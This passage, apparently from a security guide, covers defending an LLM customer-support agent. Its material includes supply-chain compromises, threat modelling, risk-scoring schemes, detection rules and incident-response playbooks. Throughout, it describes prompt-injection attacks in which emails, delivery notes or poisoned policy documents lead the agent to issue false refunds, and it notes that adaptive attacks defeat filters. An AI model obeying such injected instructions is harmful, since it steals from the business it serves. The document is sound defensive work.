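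A simpler check would have compared the package with its public source code. FutureSearch found no release on GitHub that matched either poisoned version, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats such a mismatch as a warning sign. The check would not stop every such attack. These attackers also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, so they might have created a matching release if they had expected this check.

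A "cooldown", which PyPI recommends, would also have kept out the malware in both attacks. This setting makes the installer ignore any version younger than a chosen age, such as three days. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM in under three hours and telnyx in under four, so even a one-day cooldown would have been enough. A cooldown protects users only if someone else finds the malware during the wait. PyPI relies partly on outside researchers who scan new packages, so detection does not depend entirely on users who install early.

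A cooldown also delays urgent repairs. A business that waited three days for every update would have stayed exposed to the Langflow flaw for that long after version 1.9 came out. PyPI therefore advises combining the cooldown with vulnerability scanning, and notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait for security fixes by default. The retailer could likewise wait on routine updates but install a security fix at once when an advisory covers software it runs.

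### Why a scanner belongs in the threat model

Scanners often get broad access because they have to inspect so much, and their owners tend to think of them as a defence. SATAN's password flaw had shown in 1995 that scanners can also be a security risk. Trivy did not need LiteLLM's publishing keys and could read them only because the whole build shared one environment.

The retailer's threat model has the same gap. Threat 8 covers a malicious update to a library on the agent's server, but none of the twelve rows covers the programs that scan the agent. A thirteenth could read:

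- **Trust boundary:** scanner download to the machine that runs the scans
- **Attacker:** intruder who has taken over the scanner's release process
- **Route:** poisoned update that reads every key on the machine
- **Effect:** stolen payment and database keys, followed by threat 11
- **Existing defence:** none

The retailer can cheaply reduce the risk described in this row by running the nightly prompt scan on a separate machine, with a test copy of the agent and a dummy payment key, and by pinning the scanner to a version it has reviewed. LiteLLM's developers made similar changes. They began to separate tests, security scans and publishing, and to replace stored publishing keys with ones that expire quickly. They also set up a group to build threat models. Aqua said its commercial products were unaffected because they run on an isolated platform, TechNadu reports.

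A threat model that recorded Trivy's access could also have prompted a faster response. Aqua published an account of the poisoned releases on 22 March, and Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned the next day that users' keys might be at risk. If LiteLLM's developers had replaced their publishing keys then, the attackers might have had no valid keys to use on 24 March. The developers don't deserve all the blame for the delay, because the warnings were incomplete. Robert, a critic of Aqua's handling of the incident, notes that useful detail arrived 13 days after the attack.

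### Whether scanning and patching are now too slow

Sysdig argues that organisations relying on scheduled patches have already fallen behind attackers. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks more than 83,000 CVEs. According to the project, the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. By 2023, 44% of exploited vulnerabilities had a working exploit within 24 hours of disclosure. Organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch.

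These figures cover only exploited vulnerabilities, so they don't show how likely a new flaw is to be attacked. They may also overstate the fall since 2018. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, a flaw from 2018 had over seven years to be exploited before Sysdig wrote in March 2026, while one from 2024 had at most 27 months. If more of the 2024 flaws are exploited later, that year's median will rise.

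Even so, Sysdig is right about servers that strangers can reach. An organisation that acted the median 20 days after the Langflow advisory would have done so on 6 April, a week before Langflow announced the fixed version. Sysdig concludes that the main defence must be runtime detection, which watches for suspicious behaviour on a live server. That conclusion is harder to accept because Sysdig sells runtime detection. Detection helps only once the attacker is running code, and by then a single command can copy the server's keys. Sysdig also recommends Falco's ready-made rules, which were far too noisy in King and colleagues' tests on agents.

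Many Langflow owners could have prevented the attack by keeping the server off the public internet, and LiteLLM's developers could have prevented the theft by keeping publishing keys away from the scanner. Both remedies were known beforehand. Langflow had already had a similar flaw, and PyPI already offered short-lived publishing keys, which LiteLLM adopted only after the attack. However, a large organisation has thousands of settings, and it is easier to pick out the one that mattered after an attack. On this evidence, prevention should still come first, with frequent scans for the weaknesses that remain.

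LiteLLM's users were in a weaker position because they had no control over how its developers stored keys. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the poisoned versions, so some people could have installed one without knowing that they used LiteLLM. If the retailer had installed a poisoned version, it would have had to remove the package and replace every key on the machine, starting with the one for the payment service.

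## Joining scan findings and the threat model into one view of security

A business that has installed a poisoned package can respond faster if it already keeps its scan findings and threat model in one record that links each finding to a threat and each threat to a test.

### Eight steps, from inventory to revision

For its support agent, the retailer could work through these steps:

1. List every part of the system and what each part can reach.
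2. Choose a test for each threat in the threat model.
3. Run the tests.
4. Match each finding to an attack route, and check whether an attacker could get to the weakness.
5. Rank the findings.
6. Fix each weakness or, if no fix exists, limit the damage.
7. Repeat the test that found the weakness.
8. Add a threat to the model if a finding fits none of those listed.

The inventory comes first because people can't scan parts they have forgotten. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds the model file, the standing instructions, the data sources and the tools. For the tracking tool, the retailer might record the supplier, the server's address, a hash of the approved description, the customer data in each query, and the numbers of the related threats (5 and 6).

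OWASP treats the lack of a complete tool inventory as a risk in itself, and says the inventory should cover each tool's capabilities, permissions and usage policies. The retailer could see from a list of names and versions that it runs Langflow, but not which keys an intruder could take from that server. The retailer should also regularly compare the inventory with what is running, and treat any connected tool missing from the inventory as a finding, even if the tool is harmless.

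Matching a finding to the routes an attacker could take can change how urgent it is. Suppose the version check reports a serious flaw in a library that opens PDF files. The agent ignores attachments, so a stranger has no way to get a PDF to that library, and the repair can wait. If the retailer later lets customers attach receipts, the flaw becomes urgent even though its severity score has not changed.

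A new prompt injection filter may block only the wording used in the test, so the retailer should retest with the original attack and then with several reworded versions.

The last step keeps the threat model from limiting what the retailer can learn from the scans. For example, a test email might get the agent to promise a customer free delivery for a year. That finding fits none of the 12 threats, because no refund was lost and no address leaked, but the retailer might still have to honour the promise.

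### Seven tests for twelve threats

Coverage is the share of the threats in a threat model for which a test or a detection rule exists. Suppose the retailer has no detection rules yet but has added several tests to its nightly prompt scan and weekly version check:

| Threat | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Email that triggers a false refund | Stock injections, with a dummy payment service |
| 2. Leak of another customer's details | Emails that ask about an invented customer's order |
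| 3. Flood of long emails | None |
| 4. False rule in the policy store | None |
| 5. Altered tracking tool | Hash of the tool's description; nightly lookup of an invented customer |
| 6. Instruction in a delivery note | The red team's delivery note |
| 7. Known flaw in the agent framework | Version check |
| 8. Malicious library update | None |
| 9. Backdoor in the model | None |
| 10. Database commands in an order number | Such commands, sent to a test database |
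| 11. Refund requests that bypass the model | Direct requests to the dummy payment service |
| 12. Altered standing instructions | None |

Seven of the 12 threats have a test, so coverage is 58%. The list of untested threats is more useful than the percentage. For example, a false rule in the policy document on lost parcels could affect every customer who makes a claim, and the nightly scan would not detect it.

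The weakness behind that threat is in who can edit the policy document. The agent is supposed to follow that document, so more attack prompts would not help. A suitable test is to log in to a copy of the policy store as an ordinary employee and try to change a refund rule without a colleague's approval. The test would take perhaps an hour and raise coverage to 67%.

Coverage counts tests without measuring how good they are, so a test for a backdoor in the model would raise it by the same amount, even though no search can rule a backdoor out. Coverage can also fall when the retailer learns more about its threats. If staff add the threat of a poisoned scanner and have no test for it, coverage drops from 58% to 54% (7/13), but the system is no less secure.

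### Ranking three findings

Suppose the latest tests produced three findings. A jailbreak gets the agent to write rude text in 40% of attempts. An email with a hidden instruction triggers a $200 refund in 2% of attempts. According to the version check, the agent framework has a flaw that lets anyone who can connect to the server run code on it.

| Finding | Success rate | Likely harm | Rank by success rate | Rank by consequence |
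|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude text | 40% | Embarrassment | 1 | 3 |
| False refund | 2% | $2,000 per 500 emails | 2 | 2 |
| Framework flaw | Not measured | Stolen keys and customer records | Not ranked | 1 |

If each of 500 malicious emails has a 2% chance of triggering a false $200 refund, the expected loss is 500 × 0.02 × $200 = $2,000. If a clerk reviews refunds before payment and stops 90% of the false ones, the loss falls to $200. The injection still succeeds 2% of the time, so a prompt scan that checks only the agent's refund requests would show no improvement.

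Ranking by consequence requires only a rough estimate of what a rude reply costs. Each malicious email costs the retailer $4 on average (0.02 × $200). Attempts to provoke a rude reply succeed 40% of the time, so each rude reply would have to cost $10 on average for an attempt to be as expensive as a malicious email. That seems too high, because usually the only person who sees the reply is the one who asked for it. A business whose customers are children might reasonably put the cost that high.

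The framework flaw doesn't appear in a ranking by success rate because the version check tries no attack, but the flaw could do far more harm. An intruder on the server could take the payment key and send refund requests directly, and without a daily cap, 1,000 refunds of $200 would total $200,000. The clerk's review would help only if the payment service enforced it, since an intruder who controls the framework can skip any check that runs in it.

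This ranking depends on whether strangers can connect to the server. If a firewall blocks all outside connections, an attacker needs another way into the network first, and the false refunds become more urgent. The framework flaw still needs a patch, because someone may change the firewall's settings later.

### Why ranking matters more in 2026

Three findings are easy to rank by hand, but version checks now draw on a much longer list of flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total for all of 2025.

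Forecasters expected far fewer CVEs. FIRST's first forecast for the year had a median of about 59,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) gives a mid-year update of roughly 66,000. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months, so if its count is comparable with CVE.ICU's, roughly 40,000 more followed in about 11 weeks. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of this year's flaws to AI-assisted searching.

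Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities by mid-November, and puts the exploited share at about 1.4%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains that VulnCheck divides the number of flaws added to its exploited list in a period by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Some of the exploited flaws are years old, so 1.4% is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. Zero Day Clock chooses not to calculate this ratio, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws but not the number of attacks.

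The count of 1,363 is still useful to a small team because it averages about four a day, and most will concern software that the retailer doesn't run. But the retailer should act on a serious flaw in an exposed server without waiting for evidence of attacks. Garrity found that attackers had used 23% of the flaws newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 on or before the day the CVE was published.

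It should also check more than one list. VulnCheck recorded 28 exploited flaws in AI products during those six months and saw attackers use 10 of them against its own decoy machines. Two were further flaws in Langflow, where intruders collected passwords and installed cryptocurrency miners. Neither was on CISA's KEV list when Garrity wrote.

AI-assisted searching is also creating a backlog of repairs. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in other organisations' software, but only 126 had led to published CVEs by Garrity's half-year review. More than 150 findings were past their disclosure deadline and still unpublished. These figures don't show how many flaws remain open, since developers can fix a flaw without requesting a CVE number and some findings may be duplicates or mistakes. But reports do seem to be arriving faster than developers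 can handle them. Clubic notes that Daniel Stenberg, maintainer of the file-transfer program curl, closed its reward scheme for bug reports in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming the team.

The flaws AI finds do not seem unusually dangerous so far. In Garrity's data, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 (1.3%). Garrity considers this close to the overall 1.4%, but the two percentages measure different things, and attackers had had little time to exploit many of the AI-found flaws. VulnCheck also sells data for ranking flaws, so it benefits if customers conclude they cannot fix everything.

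*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to set priorities using evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact. A public list can supply the evidence of exploitation, but exposure and business impact have to come from the retailer's own inventory and threat model.

Javed Hasan, chief executive of Lineage, argues in IT Brew's *Your AI cybersecurity scanner just found a billion vulnerabilities. Now what?* that organisations cannot catch up without automatic repair, though that would not help with flaws that no patch can fix, such as prompt injection. Chris Goettl of the software firm Ivanti says in the same article that an organisation must define how much risk it will accept before it can hand such decisions to a machine. The retailer would have to decide whether to accept an expected loss of $200 per 500 malicious emails.

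### STRIDE-AI's scores and its single test

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) turns a similar procedure into a fixed method that ends in a score. The method has six phases: set the scope, find the assets, model the threats, look for vulnerabilities, attack the system and report the results. It adapts STRIDE's categories to AI, so tampering becomes poisoning the data or model, and elevation of privilege becomes getting past the model's safety training.

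They also prescribe garak to test for jailbreaks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to test for adversarial examples. These tools cover only part of the threat list. Neither is designed to test whether someone can disable the logs, which is the example of repudiation in *STRIDE-AI*.

The score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium and anything lower is low. Likelihood is highest for attacks that automated tools let people carry out with little skill. Impact ranges from a negligible loss of quality to disasters such as a leak of personal data or a "full safety bypass".

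The risk score for the retailer's jailbreak, which produces rude text, depends on how the analyst rates its impact. Its likelihood is 5, because anyone can download the tools. If the analyst regards rude text as a slight loss of quality, the impact is 1 and the score is 5 × 1 = 5, or low. If the analyst regards any successful jailbreak as a full safety bypass, the impact is 5 and the score is 5 × 5 = 25, or critical. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that different assessors may reach different scores.

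They tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. They wrote 50 attack prompts and sent each one three times, and two reviewers judged the replies. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time. The researchers then removed markup from retrieved documents and put labels around email text so that the model would treat it as data. The success rate fell to 15%, and the risk score fell from 20 to 10.

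This shows that simple changes can stop many fixed attacks on one small model. It is weak evidence for the method as a whole:

- The case study reports no results from garak or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so it did not test the prescribed link between threats and tools.
- The likelihood scale measures how easy an attack is to attempt. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2 after the fix, but they give no rule for converting a success rate into a likelihood.
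- In the most alarming example, the chatbot announced that it had made a customer an administrator and printed a list of passwords. The description of the setup mentions no tool for doing either, so the model may have made up the whole reply.
- The percentages look rounded. Each category had 30 replies, and one reported rate, 85%, would be 25.5 of them.

Adaptive attacks usually beat a similar labelling defence in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, so the 15% probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

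### Three other scoring schemes

Other schemes use more data or more elaborate formulas, and they disagree sharply about prompt injection:

| Scheme | What it scores | Main inputs | Score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-AI | A threat to one system | An analyst's ratings | 20 out of 25 before the fix, 10 after |
| CORTEX | A type of failure in one kind of AI system | Past incidents and expert ratings | 0.756 out of 1 |
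| MCP-in-SoS | A weakness in a tool server's code | Code scans and public catalogues | 5 out of 100 |
| AIVSS | A flaw in one agent | A CVSS score and ten traits of the agent | 7.1 and 9.9 out of 10 in two scenarios |

#### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 groups. They rate each group's likelihood L by how often it appears in the incident records, and its impact I by the harm it could do. For a general-purpose public chatbot, the default calculation reduces to:

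U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

Score = 0.35 × U + 0.4375

The constant 0.4375 is the weighted sum of five ratings for the chatbot's setting, such as how much regulation applies and how many safeguards are missing. For prompt injection, L is 5 and I is 4, so U is 0.909 and the score is 0.756.

Because every threat gets the same 0.4375, the scores range only from 0.438 to 0.770. Even a failure with a likelihood of zero scores 0.438. The threshold for "critical" is 0.85, so no threat to this chatbot can reach it. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041, so the curve gives less weight to the most severe combinations, not extra weight as Muhammad and colleagues say.

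The researchers also run simulations that vary the inputs slightly. The median score for prompt injection is 0.755 and the 90th percentile is 0.771, a narrow range that mostly reflects the small variations they chose. They acknowledge that incident databases miss many cases and that the impact ratings depend heavily on expert judgement.

#### MCP-in-SoS

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) come closer to joining scans with threats in *MCP-in-SoS*. They scanned the code of 222 open-source tool servers, matched the findings to entries in the CWE catalogue of weaknesses, and linked those entries to a MITRE catalogue of attack patterns. The scans produced 15,962 findings, with at least one weakness in 191 servers (86%).

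The risk score for a weakness multiplies five numbers from the catalogues: how likely an attack is to succeed, how likely someone is to exploit the weakness, how many stages of development can introduce it, how severe the attack usually is, and how many kinds of harm can follow. The number of stages is an odd choice, because once a scan has found a weakness, how many stages could have introduced it does not affect the danger. The two likelihoods also overlap, and one is missing for 76% of the weaknesses in the catalogue. Kumar and colleagues usually fill the gap by copying the other likelihood, which in effect squares it.

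SQL injection scores 83 out of 100, but the confused-deputy weakness behind prompt injection scores only 5. Kumar and colleagues warn that the low score does not mean prompt injection is harmless, because the damage depends on what the server can reach. A threat model contains this information, which is missing from the catalogues.

The study also rates whole servers, placing 48% in the "high" band and 18% in "very high". The bands are relative to the other servers in the sample, so if every server's score halved, each would stay in the same band. The retailer therefore could not tell from the bands whether the servers as a group had become safer.

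#### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with an ordinary flaw and raises its score according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. The formula is:

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M

B is the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score. F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, of agent traits such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. T is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if working instructions exist and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

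One of OWASP's examples resembles the retailer's untested policy store. An employee poisons the documents that a public relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks company data. The base score is 5.8 and F is 7.5, which gives:

[5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97] × 1 = 8.9

This score is "high", just below the critical threshold of 9.0. It includes a full point for self-modification, although the scheme defines that rating as only for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Without that point, the score would be 8.4, still "high".

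The formula correctly draws attention to the agent's powers. In another example, the score rises from a base of 2.1 to 7.1, and OWASP advises the owner to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on the technical flaw. But seven of the ten worked examples are rated critical and the other three high, so the scheme may not help much in deciding what to fix first.

Good defences also have a limited effect on an AIVSS score. Even the strongest lowers it by only a third, whereas a clerk who stops 90% of false refunds reduces the retailer's expected loss by 90%. OWASP describes this limit as provisional and plans to adjust it using evidence from real systems. It also warns against averaging scores or treating small differences within a band as meaningful.

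### Objections to putting numbers on risk

Critics of risk scores fairly object that many of the probabilities are invented. An analyst chooses a 4 instead of a 3, a formula multiplies it by another guess, and the result looks like a measurement. The retailer can partly avoid this by using measured numbers and checking whether a plausible error would change the ranking. If 10 of 500 test emails succeeded, the true rate could easily be between 1% and 3.6%, which means a loss of about $1,000 to $3,600 per 500 emails. Even at $1,000, false refunds rank above rude text unless a rude reply costs at least $5.

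Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the steps of an attack are independent. The $200 estimate assumes that the clerk catches 90% of the false refunds that get past the agent. But an email may fool the agent because it sounds like ordinary business, in which case it may fool the clerk too. If the clerk stops only half of these refunds, the estimated loss rises to $1,000. The retailer can measure the clerk's catch rate by taking emails that have already fooled the agent and mixing them into the clerk's normal work in a test system.

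Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence that weaknesses occur together. Of the servers with flaws in their tools, 87% also had flaws in access control or related protections. But at least 81% of all servers with any weakness had flaws in those protections, so the link is weaker than the 87% figure alone implies. The data also do not show whether an attacker could use one flaw to reach the other.

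If the retailer adds up the expected losses from its findings, the total will include nothing for the poisoned policy document, because nobody has tested that threat. Yet a false rule that caused 50 wrong $35 refunds a day would cost $1,750 daily, nearly as much as 500 malicious emails. Any total should therefore appear beside the list of untested threats.

The 2% success rate is an average, so it may come from many emails that each work occasionally or from one wording that works every time. An attacker who found a reliable wording would keep using it, and 500 copies could cost the retailer $100,000. The retailer should look at the successful emails individually before relying on the average.

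These objections are good reasons to distrust a precise score, but a team still has to choose what to fix first. Without any estimates, it might fix whatever is at the top of the scanner's report.

### What posture management products can and cannot see

Companies sell "AI security posture management" products that automate part of this work. Such a product typically connects to the owner's cloud accounts and code repositories, lists the models, data stores and agents along with their settings and permissions, and checks these against a set of rules. It might warn the retailer that a copy of the order database is open to the public, or that the agent's key lets it delete records it only needs to read.

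This can be a good way to keep an inventory current, especially in a large organisation where teams start AI projects without telling the security staff. But the product can list only what its connections reach. It would probably miss a model on an employee's laptop, and it could record that the agent uses the tracking firm's server but not what happens to customer data there.

Settings also reveal little about how the agent behaves. They show that it is allowed to issue refunds, but not that 2% of malicious emails trick it into issuing one. Measuring that rate requires a prompt scan, which some products may include or import. The measured rate is still subject to the usual errors.

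A harder problem arises when settings that each look reasonable are dangerous in combination, as in Mandiant's test on an internal assistant. A product that traced the whole attack route might have raised a warning, but only if someone had configured it to treat other people's GitHub accounts as outside the trust boundary. Kumar and colleagues ran into the same limit when their catalogue data gave the confused-deputy weakness a very low score.

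Posture products also belong in the threat model. A product that can read every setting, and perhaps every stored key, would be as attractive to an attacker as Trivy was. The retailer should give it read-only access to the settings and no access to the keys.

### Whether the combination works better than either practice alone

The evidence for combining scans with threat models is mainly reasoning and individual cases. A scanner that matches known flaws could not have found the weakness in Mandiant's test, and a threat model alone could not have shown which version of Langflow was safe. Such cases are persuasive but limited evidence, because people choose them already knowing which check would have helped.

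The before-and-after result in *STRIDE-AI* does not show whether the threat model helped, because there was no comparison group. A tester who had never made a threat model could have sent the same 50 prompts, noticed that the chatbot followed instructions in emails, and added the same labels. The studies behind CORTEX and MCP-in-SoS produce rankings but do not check whether organisations that follow them suffer fewer or smaller attacks.

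A fair trial would give similar teams the same agent and the same number of hours. Some teams would only scan, some would only model threats, and the rest would do both. Attackers who did not know which method each team had used would then try to steal money and data, and the researchers would compare each team's losses and how long it took to notice the attacks. The equal hours matter because a team that does both jobs with twice the time should do better anyway.

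The retailer cannot run a trial like that, but over six months it can count how often matching a finding to an attack route changed what staff fixed first, and how often a test found an open route that the threat model had marked as closed. If neither happens, the joint record is probably not worth maintaining.

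## Turning findings into detection rules and response plans, 2025 and 2026

The retailer's joint record shows that 2% of malicious test emails trigger a false refund. It does not yet cover how staff would notice one during normal work or how they should respond. No patch will remove the weakness, so the retailer needs a detection rule for the attack and a response plan that specifies who acts and what they switch off first.

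### What to log for each refund

An investigator has to be able to follow a refund back from the payment to the text that caused it. The retailer could log:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and time | Case 48213, 14:02:11 | Joins the records of different programs |
| Source text | The email, the policy document and the tracking firm's reply | Shows where an instruction came from |
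| Versions | Hashes of the model file, standing instructions and tool descriptions | Shows what has changed |
| Model output | The exact text, before the framework acts on it | Shows what the model requested |
| Tool call | Refund, order 7719, $200 | Shows what the agent tried to do |
| Identity used | The agent's payment key | Separates the agent from clerks and other programs |
| Result | Paid to the card ending 0417 | Shows what to recover |

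The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends recording most of this. It notes that a model generally gives different outputs for the same input, so investigators cannot recover a lost reply by repeating the input.

The payment service should keep its own log in storage that the agent's server cannot alter. Every refund in that log should match a tool call in the framework's log. A refund with no matching call suggests that a thief is using the agent's key directly (threat 11), which a search of the inbox would not reveal.

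SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* advises sending agent logs to the monitoring system that staff already use, since a separate one becomes "a second console nobody watches". For a small retailer, that system may be the program that already alerts someone when the website goes down.

Logging full emails helps investigators, but it also makes the log worth stealing, because the emails contain addresses and private complaints. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* advises deciding how to handle this trade-off before an incident. The retailer might keep source text for 30 days, restrict who can read it, and keep the refund records for longer. The log will also contain the attackers' instructions. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools that analyse evidence, so a language model that summarises the log should have no access to refunds or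 keys.

### A rule for false refunds

Threat 1 is a dishonest customer who gets refunds for parcels that arrived. The retailer could raise an alert whenever the agent requests a lost-parcel refund and one of these is true:

- the carrier lists the parcel as delivered
- the same card received another refund in the past 30 days

Neither condition depends on the wording of the email, so rephrasing the attack does not evade the rule. The rule will still wrongly flag a customer whose parcel a neighbour stole, and it will miss a first-time fraudster whose parcel is still in transit. An intruder who controls the tracking server could also change "delivered" to "lost".

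A team can test the rule against the scan findings. If 10 of 500 test emails produced a false refund, the rule should have raised an alert for all 10. If it raised only six alerts, it missed 40% of a small sample, and the four emails it missed may show what condition to add.

A rule can also cover threats that are hard to test for. This rule would catch many refunds triggered by a backdoor in the model, whatever the trigger phrase, raising the retailer's coverage from seven threats to eight. Three more simple rules would raise it to 11 of 12 (92%). They would send an alert when the day's computing bill passes a set amount, when someone edits the refund policy, or when the standing instructions change without an approved request. Only the malicious library update would still have neither a test nor a rule.

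### Why most alerts can be false

The retailer might also buy a classifier that reads incoming mail and flags anything that looks like prompt injection. Suppose 10,000 emails arrive each day in the busy season and 10 are hostile. A classifier that catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce:

- true alerts: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alerts: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

Only 9 of about 109 alerts (8%) would be real. Reviewing all of them at five minutes each would take one person about nine hours a day. The next table shows how these figures change with the classifier or the number of attacks.

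| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches 99% instead of 90% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Original classifier, 500 hostile emails among the 10,000 | 450 | 95 | 83% |

Catching more attacks barely helps, because almost all the alerts come from the harmless emails. So a vendor's detection rate is of little use without a false-alarm rate measured on mail like the retailer's. The extreme case is the ready-made rules that raised an alert in every agent session, harmless or not.

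The last row shows that the same classifier becomes much more informative during a large attack. The retailer could ignore single flags and page someone when the hourly count is far above normal.

It could also investigate a flagged email only if the agent requests a refund in response. If 3% of ordinary emails lead to a refund, about three of the 100 false alerts remain. At a 2% success rate, the 10 hostile emails produce 0.2 false refunds a day, of which the classifier catches 0.18. Staff then have about three emails a day to read instead of 109, though only about 6% of the alerts are real, a lower share than before. They would have more to read if genuine refund requests resemble attacks more than other mail does.

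SC Media describes a general trade-off in which narrow rules miss new kinds of failure and broad ones tire analysts by flagging legitimate behaviour. The retailer can use a broad rule to collect cases for weekly review and a narrow one to wake someone at night.

### Who acts, and what they switch off first

For an alert about a false refund, the plan might be:

1. The payment service holds the refund and pages the support supervisor on duty.
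2. The supervisor compares the email with the order. If the refund looks false, or is still unclear after five minutes, the supervisor switches off the refund tool in the payment service.
3. An engineer copies the logs before restarting or changing anything.
4. The engineer checks that every refund that day matches a tool call. If one does not, the engineer revokes the payment key.
5. Staff look for similar emails and try to recover the money.
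6. A manager checks whether anyone's personal data left the system, because that may start a legal deadline.
7. The engineer tests the repaired agent with the original email and reworded versions, then turns refunds back on with a lower limit for the first week.

The agent can keep answering questions about parcels while clerks handle refunds. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, which is sensible before wiping a server. But switching off one tool destroys no evidence, and waiting could cost $200 per email.

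The supervisor needs authority to act alone. In CoSAI's example division of responsibilities, an incident commander answers for the decision to take a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers are consulted. A business should be able to pause refunds at any hour without consulting a lawyer first.

Only the hold on a single refund should be automatic. If every alert switched off the whole tool, 100 false alerts a day would leave it permanently off, and an attacker could stop all refunds with one obviously malicious email.

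### CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection

A playbook is a response plan for one kind of incident, sometimes in a form that software can run. CoSAI's sample for prompt injection has these steps:

1. A program scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns.
2. If it finds none, the playbook ends.
3. If it finds one, the response depends on the source:
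   - For a user's message, suspend the session and have a person review the conversation.
   - For a retrieved document, check the documents more strictly, rank them lower or remove the content.
   - For the agent's configuration, take the agent offline and start a security review.
4. Send the security team an alert with a trace of what happened.
5. Record the incident.

Separating the sources is useful because suspending a customer's session would not fix a false rule in the policy store. The first step is the weak point, because the playbook ends there if an attack matches no known pattern, and Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks get past most filters. The retailer should therefore also start the playbook when a refund looks suspicious.

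No step involves checking what the agent did before the scan found the attack. If a false policy document has been in place for a week, the wrong refunds from that week still have to be found after the document is removed. Suspending a session also stops only one sender, who can write again from another address.

Other parts of the framework fill some of these gaps. CoSAI recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions for agents, and quarantining the data source for systems that look up documents. It also suggests lowering a basic model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its replies are. That seems a poor defence against prompt injection, since an attack that already works most of the time may work even more reliably at a lower temperature.

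The sample also needs editing before software can run it. CoSAI presents it as an example of CACAO, an OASIS standard for machine-readable playbooks, but it uses a "decision" step, which is not in the framework's own list of CACAO step types.

### Replaying, patching and isolating

Conventional response often relies on reproducing a fault, patching it and disconnecting the infected machine. Each of these is less dependable with an agent.

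An attack that worked once may fail when replayed. If an attack email succeeds 2% of the time, an engineer would need 149 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). Because one successful test cannot verify a fix, Microsoft recommends testing it under varied conditions and then monitoring the system for a set period.

The retailer also cannot patch a model the way it would patch a software library. It can choose another model, change the instructions or filter the input, but each of these may affect how the agent treats honest customers.

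According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 warned that isolating one host may not stop an agent with access to several tools and connected services, so an attack may continue elsewhere. The workshop had more than 400 participants, and NIST summarised it that November in Internal Report 8621. Participants also called for more attention to revoking credentials and to containment based on what an agent has permission to do. For the retailer, this means keeping a list of every key the agent holds and where each one works.

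NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible split into Part A, on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and Part B, on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST had already proposed much the same split in its workshop slides. It may also update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover evidence from models.

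The road map has no deadlines. NIST published the guide in 2004 and revised it in 2012 and 2025, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), and this history suggests that the retailer should not wait. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents that an agent itself causes, not counting actions produced by prompt injection.

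### Containment within an hour

Microsoft advises organisations to have at least one containment action they can take within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't yet know the cause. It divides the response into three stages. In the first hour, the team blocks known malicious inputs, turns on filters and restricts access. Over the first 24 hours, it extends those measures to related attacks. Repairs to the underlying system follow over days or weeks.

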